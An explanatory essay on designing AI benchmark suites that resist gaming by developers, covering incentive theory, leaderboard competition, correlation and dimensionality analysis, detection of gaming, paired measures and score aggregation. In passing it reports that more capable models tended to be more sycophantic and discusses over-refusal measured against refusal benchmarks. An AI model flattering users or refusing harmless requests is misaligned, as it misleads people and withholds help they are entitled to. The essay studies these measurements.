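The example optimistically assumes that real improvement raises every measure. If it raises only q of them, and a trick raises k, gaming is more rewarding when kb > qa, regardless of the suite's size. An extra measure discourages gaming only if real improvement raises it and the existing tricks do not. Twelve measures of unrelated skills may therefore discourage gaming no better than six, because progress in mathematics will not raise translation scores. The measures that best discourage gaming depend on the same ability but differ in format, grading and source of questions.

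The assumption that gaming and improvement take equal effort is also optimistic. Practising a question format usually takes far less effort than training a better model. If a unit of gaming took a tenth as much effort as a unit of improvement, a suite would need more than 60 measures, instead of more than six, to make improvement the better choice, even if every trick raised only one measure. However, the example also assumes that gaming never gets harder. In practice, the first few points on each measure are probably easy to game and the later ones hard, so a developer would take the easy points on every measure and then turn to improvement. Adding measures would therefore change how developers divide their effort between gaming and improvement, but it wouldn't end gaming.

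The developer in the example also cares only about the average, and nobody detects or punishes the tricks. A developer that plans to advertise only its best result gains the full b from gaming one measure, no matter how many other measures the suite contains.

There is little published evidence on k. In the 2025 translation competition, a system trained on one of the five metrics and on a version of another had the highest average across all five, so k was probably much closer to five than to one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many tasks a developer must train on to come first under different ranking rules, but it assumes that training on one task doesn't change the scores on the others. A designer could estimate k before launch by giving a small team a budget to raise the draft suite's average by any means, then counting the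 measures that rose and checking whether anything improved outside the suite.

### When a scoring rule can reward improvement at all

The example used a plain average. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2020) shows when different weights or a different formula can do better. In its model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises some observable features at known rates, with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and may reward them by any rule that never lowers the reward when a feature rises.

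Kleinberg and Raghavan's running example is a student with an exam and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating in the exam raises only the exam mark, and copying answers raises only the homework mark. Suppose 20 minutes of cheating and 30 minutes of copying would raise both marks as much as an hour of study. Then no grading rule will make the student study, because the student can get the same marks in 50 minutes and use the other ten to raise them further. If matching the hour of study would take 70 minutes, some grading rule does make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this comparison determines whether such a rule exists, and that whenever one does, a weighted sum of the measured features (here, the two marks) works too.

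The same test applies to the 12-measure suite. If each trick raises one measure by 6a, a developer needs a sixth of a unit of gaming per measure, or two units in all, to match one unit of improvement. Because this is more than one unit, some set of weights can make developers prefer improvement. If four tricks raise three measures each and together cover the suite, matching takes only two-thirds of a unit, and no set of weights will make developers prefer improvement. If only one trick raises three measures and the rest raise one each, matching takes one and two-thirds units. The plain average still rewards gaming more than improvement in this case, but counting the three related measures as one makes developers prefer improvement by cutting the gain from any trick to 0.6a.

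A designer can use the theorem to avoid wasting time on weights when the measures themselves are at fault. Its main limitation is that the evaluator has to know every activity and its rates. Benchmark designers do not know which tricks developers will discover, and one easy, broadly applicable trick can make a suite that passed the test fail it. The theorem also applies to only one person at a time, so it does not cover cases where a developer only has to beat a rival.

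### Work that no measure covers

Even a suite that developers cannot game may worsen the qualities it doesn't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard analysis of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each point on a measure of each task. The measures are noisy, and the worker dislikes risk. The worker puts effort into each task until the pay from one more unit of effort only just makes up for the added tiredness or lost time.

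Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the two compete for the worker's attention. A higher rate for task 1 then draws effort away from task 2. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best rate reduces to

α = B₁ − dB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer, and d is how much effort leaves task 2 for each unit added to task 1. If the measured task is worth 3, the unmeasured task 4, and d is one half, the employer should pay a rate of 1 instead of 3. If d is 1, the formula gives a negative number, and the employer does best to pay no bonus at all. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a flat wage. They mention teachers, who might drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity if their pay depended on test scores.

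Their analysis also implies that when tasks compete for attention, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the others. If a suite has an excellent mathematics test but a very noisy honesty test, it is therefore too early to reward mathematics scores strongly, even though the suite nominally covers both.

The employment model does not apply directly to benchmarks. The employer in the model sets the pay, but a benchmark's maintainer does not control developers' rewards, which come from customers, investors and journalists. The maintainer cannot tell these groups to care less about the mathematics score, and can only change what the suite measures and how.

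Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reached a harsher conclusion in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value many attributes of the world, all drawing on limited resources, and a machine pursues an objective that includes only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

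An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose users' benefit is log x + log y, a benchmark measures only x, and x and y together can use at most 10 units of resources. A model starts with x = 1 and y = 5, which gives a benefit of about 1.6. The developer first uses the four spare units to raise x to 5, and the benefit doubles to 3.2. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks. The benefit falls to 2.2 at x = 9 and y = 1, reaches about zero at x = 9.9 and y = 0.1, and keeps falling as y approaches zero. The benchmark score rises throughout, so anyone who judged the benchmark by its early years would have concluded that it helped users.

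Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that losing the last of an attribute does very great harm. If the benefit were just x + y, moving a unit from y to x would leave users no worse off. The second is that the attributes compete. Some qualities of AI models seem to, such as speed and thoroughness, but others improve together. In HELM, accurate models were usually robust and fair as well. Leaving a quality out of the metric does little damage if it improves with general ability, at least until developers optimise only what is measured. Real developers also stop well short of endless optimisation when customers complain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves show that the outcome improves if people can revise the objective as they go.

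Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, prove a related result for suites of AI tasks. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and publishes a fixed selection, and a developer then trains the model that scores best on it. They prove that for any such suite, there is some set of tasks and weights of social importance for which the developer's model falls short of the best possible one. The theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists and does not give the size of the loss, so it is weaker than the accompanying text, which calls the loss unavoidable.

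Developers respond differently if the evaluator picks one task at random and keeps the pick secret. Truong and colleagues show that a developer then trains for whatever it believes might come up, including tasks the evaluator does not have, so secrecy can broaden its effort. The loss to society is at most 4BD, where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and D is the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so this bound is informative only when D is below a quarter, which means the developer already has a fairly accurate idea of which tasks matter.

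### Developers who compete for rank

All of these models have a single developer facing a scoring rule. But on a leaderboard the reward depends on rank, so a developer's gain from a trick depends on how close its rivals' scores are. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this as a game in which a benchmark designer moves first and the developers respond.

Each developer i has a model of fixed quality θᵢ, which the other developers know but the designer does not. It can buy an amount e of training aimed at the benchmark, at a cost c(e), and the model then scores v(θᵢ, e). If the model finishes in place j, the developer's payoff is

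Rⱼ − c(e),

where Rⱼ is what place j is worth in customers and attention. The designer wants the ranking to match true quality. Chen and colleagues assume that a better model scores higher for the same effort, that the returns to effort diminish, and that a weaker model finds it no easier to catch up at high scores than at low ones.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by departing alone. Their first theorem shows that in any equilibrium where each developer settles on a definite amount of effort, the ranking is correct except for ties. If ties also go to the better model, no developer in such an equilibrium trains for the benchmark. But their other main theorem shows that such an equilibrium often does not exist. There is none when a developer could overtake the model just above it with less effort than the higher place is worth.

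Competition for first place can keep developers' spending from settling at a stable level. In an example with two developers, model A scores 80 and model B scores 79 when neither developer trains for the test. First place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing, and each extra point costs 10. B's developer can therefore spend slightly more than 10 to win 100. A's developer responds, and the two outbid each other until overtaking A would cost B's developer more than 100. B's developer then spends nothing, so A's developer has no reason to keep spending either. Once A's developer stops, B's developer can profitably overtake again.

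According to the abstract, current benchmarks lead to games without any Nash equilibrium, but this is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The proof rules out only equilibria in which developers make definite choices, not those in which they randomise, as they might when each has to guess what the others are doing. Whether current leaderboards meet the theorem's condition is also an empirical question. Chen and colleagues estimate how much training it takes to overtake a rival but do not measure what a higher place is worth.

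The condition is easiest to meet when scores lie close together. This happens on saturated benchmarks and, as Chen and colleagues point out, on very hard new ones, where every model does badly. Replacing an easy test with an extremely hard one may therefore make small tricks worthwhile from the start.

#### Common training as a deterrent

Chen and colleagues study a remedy in which every model receives common training before the test. The designer announces this training in advance to change what developers do. A model that has already had plenty of practice gains little from more, so overtaking a rival takes a lot of effort. Chen and colleagues prove that more common training never reduces that effort. They also show that, with enough common training, no developer gains by adding its own.

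Researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. According to the curves, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the models' ranking when they had no common training, but it would take at least 384,668 extra steps after 3,000 steps of common training.

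Chen and colleagues extrapolated the larger number, which corresponds to about three million training examples, from the fitted curves instead of running the training. The models also came from one family and differed clearly in size, while rival companies' leading models can be much closer in quality. The direction of the effect is credible, but the ratio between the two numbers is weak evidence about other leaderboards. Chen and colleagues also estimate that about four steps of common training would deter overtaking if the prize were worth 1,000 steps of effort. That figure leaves out a constant in their formula, so it shows at most that the requirement may be small.

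The model assumes that quality is fixed and that developers can only game the score or refrain, so it cannot show how they would choose between gaming and improvement. It also has only one score, so it cannot show whether a suite of measures would reduce the competition.

### Competitors who can also improve

*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which each competitor has a private level of ability and divides effort between "creative" and "mechanistic" work. Creative work is more productive for abler competitors. Mechanistic work raises the score by the same amount whatever the competitor's ability, and AI tools make it more productive. The organiser values only the creative work but sees only the score. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, by contrast, all the tasks benefit the employer and the worker has no rivals.

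Qiu and colleagues define manipulation as the extra mechanistic work a person does when competing rather than working alone. They prove that competitors below some level of ability always manipulate and that those above it do not. The score separates strong from weak competitors as long as it depends enough on creative work. If tools make mechanistic work productive enough, everyone relies on it, and the score no longer reflects ability. This suggests that developers who are behind will be the first to game a suite of benchmarks, and that the benchmarks can stop reflecting ability when gaming them becomes easier, even if they don't change.

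Qiu and colleagues also find that giving the top places a larger share of the reward leads to more creative work. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, in whose model a large jump in reward between neighbouring places sets off the race to overtake. But Chen and colleagues treat quality as fixed, so a bigger prize can only increase gaming. Qiu and colleagues assume that competitors can improve, and that the ablest do so most easily, so a bigger prize also encourages improvement. The first assumption probably fits the last weeks before a release, when the developer has a finished model and can still tune it. The second looks more realistic over several years. A maintainer can't control market rewards in either case, though the organiser of a prize competition chooses how to divide the money.

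Qiu and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 programs submitted to machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. They had a language model list the creative and mechanistic techniques in each program, and checked the lists with human readers and other language models. More able competitors used more creative techniques (about 50% more according to one passage of the paper and about twice as many according to another) but roughly the same number of mechanistic ones. They scored about 4% higher.

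These differences fit the model but only weakly test its claims about gaming. Mechanistic work includes trying many settings for a program, which may well improve the program, so the amount of mechanistic work is not a measure of gaming. The competitions also took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They can show that scores separated strong and weak competitors when AI tools were poor, but not that good tools eliminate this separation.

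### Whether common measures make models alike

A suite may also influence which abilities developers work on. The separate measures will remain informative to users if developers specialise, but if every developer responds by building the same kind of model, scores will tend to rise together and produce similar rankings, and most of the measures will stop adding information. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines which outcome to expect.

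In their model, each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. The evaluator sets the weight of each ability, and developers differ in how efficiently they turn investment into each one. All investment goes toward real improvement rather than gaming, so the model complements Chen and colleagues' model, which covers only gaming.

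#### What the theorems establish

Raman and colleagues prove that if developers all turn investment into abilities in the same way, an equilibrium exists in which they all build models with the same profile. Under stronger conditions, nearly identical methods lead to nearly identical profiles. Large and lasting differences in cost keep the profiles different.

One of their examples has two developers and two equally weighted abilities. Each developer is four times as efficient at one ability as at the other, and their strengths are opposite. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its strong ability and nothing in its weak one. At that point, a little more investment in the strong ability would raise either developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost of a unit. Investing in the weak ability would raise it by only 1/36 per unit. Specialising is therefore the best choice for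 both, even though they face identical measures.

However, developers with different methods can still produce similar models. In a second example, which Raman and colleagues solved numerically, the two developers invest in different things but end up with almost perfectly parallel profiles, because the common weights draw both towards the same mix of abilities. A suite designer who wants variety therefore cannot rely on different methods alone.

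The rule for combining results may also affect how developers respond. According to Raman and colleagues, *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that an ordinary win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted versions encourage specialisation.

Raman and colleagues also prove that the gaps between developers shrink to zero under certain conditions, but much of that conclusion is built into the conditions. One version of the proof assumes that developers focus on improving the abilities where they trail. Another derives this behavior from developers' incentives, but only if a developer that is behind can still make good progress with every kind of investment.

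#### What the leaderboard data show

The data are ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public-vote leaderboard now called LM Arena, between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues took each developer's best model at each date and compared its ratings in eight categories, after removing the effects of the developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. This left a profile of relative strengths.

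On average, the profiles were no more alike than chance would produce. The mean similarity between two developers was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.051 when the researchers shuffled the data. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was consistently above or consistently below its expected rating in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were always weaker than expected in English, and Cohere's were always stronger in creative writing. Such long runs would hardly ever occur if the results were random and independent, but consecutive quarters are not independent when a developer's best model is the same in both. The overall size of these differences grew at first and later shrank, so the data do not rule out a slow convergence.

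Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. With each new leading model, a gap that was 10 points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement. Raman and colleagues corrected for noise in the ratings, which alone would produce some of this pattern. But their estimate compares each developer with its own average in a category over about nine releases. Comparisons over so few releases tend to show some catching up even when ratings drift at random, so 4.8 may be too high.

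The leading models also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%. Usage also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers in use (a count that gives more weight to developers with larger shares) rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026.

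Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of this. Developers also copy one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and train on similar text, and each of these could narrow the gaps without a common measure. Part of the crowding may even come from the voters, who will find it harder to choose between models if more of them answer everyday requests well. The ratings would then draw together even where the models still differ on difficult work.

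## Choosing measures that add information

A suite can contain many benchmarks and still provide only one or two separate measurements. If the models that do well on a mathematics test also do well on tests of science, law and coding, the later scores mostly repeat the first. A designer can easily check for this with a table of existing models' scores. Even if the check finds few separate measurements, the designer has reason to keep some overlapping benchmarks, because they help to expose gaming.

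### Counting separate measurements

The usual method is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales the scores so that each benchmark has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, and the eigenvalues for k benchmarks add up to k.

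The effective number of dimensions is

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues. If the benchmarks are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and D equals k. If they all give the same information, the first eigenvalue is k, the rest are zero, and D is 1.

Take ten benchmarks on which every pair has a correlation of 0.8. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and the other nine are 0.2 each, so

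D = 10² / (8.2² + 9 × 0.2²) = 100 / 67.6 ≈ 1.5.

An eleventh benchmark with the same correlations would raise D by less than 0.01, and adding more such benchmarks could never raise it above 1.56. An eleventh benchmark uncorrelated with the others would raise D by 0.28.

A benchmark that gave out random scores would raise D just as much. Before treating a low correlation as evidence of new information, the designer should split the benchmark's questions in half and check that both halves rank the models similarly. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) applied the formula to individual tasks and got 29 dimensions for BigCodeBench, a practical coding benchmark, but only eight or nine were larger than chance would produce. They recommend using D to screen for redundancy, not as a literal count of abilities.

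### How few dimensions real suites have

Early studies found one dominant component in benchmark scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first was close to a general average, while the second gave more weight to mathematics and coding.

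Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a similar component that explained 71% of the variance across 26 chat models. They then asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything else. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a 0.81 correlation with the general component. A developer could therefore have reported progress on truthfulness just by training a larger model. The correlation was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, or telling users the answer they prefer, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

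Even the choice of formula can decide whether a measure adds information. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also rewards correct answers. The other, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and results, had a correlation of 0.20. Adding the Brier score to a suite that already reports accuracy would therefore provide little new information.

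Newer and more varied benchmark collections have more dimensions, but still far fewer dimensions than benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was of borderline significance and contrasted tasks in which a model operates software with tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this second component, hence the title.

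Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Labels such as "coding" and "mathematics" are therefore a poor guide to whether two benchmarks overlap. These correlations may overstate how similarly the benchmarks rank current models, because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

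In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated D for whole collections of models and again for the half of each collection with the higher average scores.

| Suite | Number of scores | D, all models | D, better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Both versions of that leaderboard | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI's benchmarks | 31 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

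On the first three suites, the better models differ from one another in more ways than the models in the full collection do. Removing the weak models removes much of the variation in general ability, so the remaining differences make up a larger share of the total. But some of those differences are noise. Wang's figure for the better half of LiveBench, 4.7, comes from only 19 models, and a formula in *BenchScope* gives a D of about 5.1 for purely random scores from 19 models on seven tests. The 12-benchmark result is much firmer, since random scores would give about 11.

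A designer should calculate D on the models that users will choose between. A company deciding among five leading models gains nothing from knowing that all of them beat a small model from 2023.

A low D also does not guarantee that the benchmarks agree on the leader. Wang split the 12 benchmarks into random halves 500 times, and in 92% of the splits a different model ranked first in each half. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found one component that accounted for 95% of the variance. Yet two tests of scoring software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models differently, agreeing on the order of only about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The disagreement coincided with different rules for extracting and marking answers, so some of what looks like a second ability may come from the marking program.

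### Benchmarks that share a label

Designers often add a benchmark because its name suggests that it measures an ability their current set misses. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds questions on a given subject among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. For several subjects, they compared how eight models ranked on a specialised benchmark with how they ranked on the questions the tool found. The rankings matched well on some subjects and partly reversed on others. On Hinduism, models near the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom when they had to choose a continuation for a passage instead.

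Reading the questions suggested why the benchmarks disagreed. Some used different formats or marking rules. Others defined the ability differently. For example, one "puzzle" test involved counting coloured objects on a desk, while another included a request for help with a crossword. Some tested knowledge directly, and others tested whether the model could apply it. The size of the disagreement is uncertain because the comparison covered only eight models, but a designer can find the same causes by reading twenty questions from each benchmark.

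Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined the problem on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. A reasoning test and a knowledge test ranked models as similarly as two tests of the same ability did. Tests of safety qualities such as bias often ranked models differently even when they were meant to measure the same thing, although Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may simply cover several qualities.

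In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge formed a separate group. BBQ, a popular bias test, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests when it was scored by accuracy. One of its questions describes two people who go to the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not say, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reading. According to Desai and colleagues, this accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent announcements of commercial models.

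These findings are a reason to vary the format of tests as well as their subject. If three tests of different abilities all use the same AI judge, some of their agreement will come from the judge's biases. A designer who wants to know whether models reason well should include at least two formats and look for models whose rank depends on the format.

### What correlation cannot show

A correlation between two scores across existing models does not show what would happen if a developer tried to raise one of them. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, across 4,576 models. Larger and better-trained models do well on both, which is enough to produce the correlation. But a developer who trained a model on leaked MMLU-Pro answers would raise its MMLU-Pro score and might not change its BBH score.

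Conversely, two tests may have a low correlation because they cover unrelated subjects, yet use the same AI judge, so one trick that exploits the judge can raise both scores. The number of measures needed to deter gaming depends on how many scores one trick can raise, and D does not measure this.

In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI explains that even a very large general component in scores could have either of two causes. One underlying ability might improve everything, or developers might be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

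Whether a designer can safely drop a redundant benchmark depends on why its scores correlate with those of the benchmark that remains. If one ability drives both scores, the remaining benchmark will continue to track the dropped one. If developers have been working to improve each score separately, dropping one benchmark may remove a reason to work on what it measures, and the correlation may disappear. Before dropping it, the maintainer could stop publishing its scores but keep running it on a few new models each year to see whether the correlation holds.

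Correlations from a handful of models are unreliable too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two safety tests for AI agents. With seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was 0.02. A rough 95% interval for the first figure runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so the seven-model result did not establish a trade-off.

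### Detecting gaming when two scores diverge

Overlapping benchmarks add little coverage, but they can be used to check each other. If two scores have moved together across hundreds of models, it is unusual for a developer's new model to improve on only one of them.

The correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that both benchmarks have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 points, and that a straight line describes their relation. (These numbers are invented, and 0.96 is a rank correlation, so the example is approximate.) A model that scores b on BBH should then score about

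50 + 0.96(b − 50)

on MMLU-Pro, with a typical error of 12√(1 − 0.96²), or 3.4 points.

A developer's previous model scored 60 on both BBH and MMLU-Pro, which fits the pattern. Its new model scores 61 on BBH and 72 on MMLU-Pro, 11.4 points above the formula's MMLU-Pro prediction of 60.6. That gap is 3.4 times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ordinary model would exceed its prediction by that much about once in 3,000 cases.

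The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the correlation. Sha and Zhao found values between 0.88 and 0.97 in different groups of models. The table shows the same calculation for 0.88 and for Epoch's median of 0.73.

| Correlation | Predicted score | Typical error | Excess, in typical errors | Chance for an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 60.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.88 | 59.7 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1 in 65 |
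| 0.73 | 58.0 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 1 in 23 |

The pairs of benchmarks that add least to D therefore make the best checks. A designer might publish one benchmark from such a pair and keep the other private, so that developers cannot easily raise their scores on both.

The odds in the table are optimistic. A maintainer who checks thousands of models should expect one or two to exceed even the 1-in-3,000 limit by chance. If the maintainer has only ten earlier models to estimate the line from, a given model's chance of exceeding that limit rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 7 in 1,000. Real errors may also include more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

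Comparing a score with the rest of the suite would reduce reliance on a single companion measure. Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given value on Epoch's index. The index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates one capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A maintainer who uses such curves to look for gaming should first recalculate the model's index value without the suspect benchmark, because an inflated score would otherwise raise that value and, with it, the expected score.

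A divergence justifies investigation but doesn't prove gaming. The developer may have worked on a real ability that only one test measures, as Anthropic apparently did with coding, or the marking program may have rejected correct answers on the other test. Newly written questions in the suspect benchmark's format can help distinguish these explanations from gaming. The check also misses any trick that raises both scores. Nobody seems to have measured how often it detects known gaming, though a fairly simple experiment could do this with models deliberately trained on leaked questions.

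### Paired measures

Evaluators can also pair two measures so that the careless way of improving one worsens the other. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an example from its index of model performance. AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions and reports accuracy separately from the hallucination rate, which reflects how readily a model gives false answers.

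Suppose a model can reliably answer 400 of 1,000 questions. If it abstains on the other 600, its accuracy is 40% and it gives no false answers. If it guesses on all 600 and is right 5% of the time, its accuracy rises to 43%, but it gives 570 false answers. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank the guessing model higher, while a model that refused every question would get a perfect score if only hallucination were shown. Showing both scores means a developer has to improve the model's knowledge or its ability to identify questions it can't answer. Contamination remains a problem, because a model that has memorised the test answers will do better on both scores.

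AutomationBench-AA includes the second measure in its scoring. It tests AI agents on a private set of 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and that the agent must not break. A program checks both at the end. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it achieved.

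For example, an agent might have to send reminders to ten customers with overdue bills, with a guardrail against writing to customers who have paid. An agent that wrote to every customer would score zero despite achieving every objective, and so would an agent that did nothing. The rule strongly deters careless work, but an agent could get a low total because it was reckless or because it was incapable. The maintainer can help readers tell which by also publishing the number of violations.

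Desai and colleagues provide evidence that such pairs can work as intended. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless ones that look suspicious. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Making a model refuse more requests indiscriminately therefore improves its result on the first benchmark but worsens its result on the second. A model that improves on both has probably become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

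The effective number of dimensions, D, undervalues these pairs because it depends on the square of each correlation. Two tests with a correlation of −0.9 have a D of 1.1, the same as two with a correlation of 0.9. A designer who selected benchmarks by D alone could discard one test in a pair as redundant, and developers could then raise scores on the other without regard for what the discarded test measured.

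### Coverage of human work

All these methods compare existing benchmarks, so they cannot show how much a suite leaves out. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. Mercor, which makes its own benchmarks, used a language model to match questions from 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of 18,797 tasks in 923 occupations. It counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it, and 924 tasks, or about 5%, met that threshold.

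The figure of one tenth probably underestimates what all benchmarks cover. Mercor left out saturated benchmarks and tests that only ask questions, required most of the others to have public tasks, and limited the number per group of occupations. It acknowledges that an incomplete list understates coverage by an unknown amount. Many of the uncovered hours also presumably go to physical work, which a language model could not do. But five questions are far too few to measure how well a model does a task, so "covered" overstates what the benchmarks measure. Human experts checked the matching only on Mercor's own benchmarks, which are among the 29.

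The variation in coverage across occupations is more useful to a designer than the total. The benchmarks covered at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They covered lawyers' work heavily but barely covered that of legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could affect all three. They were more likely to cover occupations with a larger total wage bill. Ease of grading probably matters too, since Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

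Similar gaps exist within a single skill. Diddee and colleagues searched for questions that ask a model to write a function in a given programming language. An AI judge rated 87% of the results relevant for Python but only 10% for Go, so a high "coding" score may be weak evidence of how well a model writes Go.

A benchmark may add little information even if it covers a subject that the existing suite does not. For example, if the suite already predicts how models rank on court clerks' work, a new benchmark for that work would change few decisions. The only way to find out is to test some of the work. A designer could collect fifty tasks from an occupation the suite does not cover, run a dozen models on them, and compare the results with the suite's predictions. With so few tasks and models, only a large disagreement would be convincing, but that would be enough to show where a full benchmark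 is worth building.

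## Combining the scores or reporting them separately

After choosing a set of measures, a designer must decide whether to publish a combined score. A combined score gives developers one number to raise, and its formula determines how many of the measures they must game to rank first. Some formulas require gaming most of the measures, but under those formulas the order of two models can depend on which other models are included in the ranking.

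### Five ways to combine scores

The arithmetic mean is the usual choice. The median is the middle score once a model's scores are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle scores if the number of tasks is even. Three other rules ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the models on each task:

- Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks.
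- The Borda count gives a model one point for each model it beats on each task and adds up the points. Without ties, it produces the same ranking as mean win rate.
- Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and puts A above B if A does better than B on more tasks than it does worse.

Suppose model Y scores 80 on each of four tasks, model Z scores 70 on each, and model X scores 60 on the first task and 75 on the other three. Y leads under all five rules. X's developer then obtains the test data, and training on one task's data raises X's score on that task to 100 without changing its other scores. The table compares X with Y when the developer starts with the first task, where X has the most to gain.

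| Tasks trained on | Mean, X against Y | Median, X against Y | Mean win rate, X against Y | Tasks won, X against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25 to 80 | 75 to 80 | 37.5% to 100% | 0 to 4 |
| One | 81.25 to 80 | 75 to 80 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 1 to 3 |
| Two | 87.5 to 80 | 87.5 to 80 | 75% to 75% | 2 to 2 |
| Three | 93.75 to 80 | 100 to 80 | 87.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 1 |

X takes sole first place after one task under the mean, after two under the median, and after three under mean win rate, the Borda count or pairwise majority. Under the mean, X's 20-point lead on the first task outweighs its three 5-point deficits. Under mean win rate, a 20-point lead counts the same as a 1-point lead, so X has to beat Y on most tasks.

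### How many tasks a developer has to train on

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues ask the same question about two real suites, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training on a task's test data then resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate to the top of the ballot without reordering the others, which election theorists call shift bribery.

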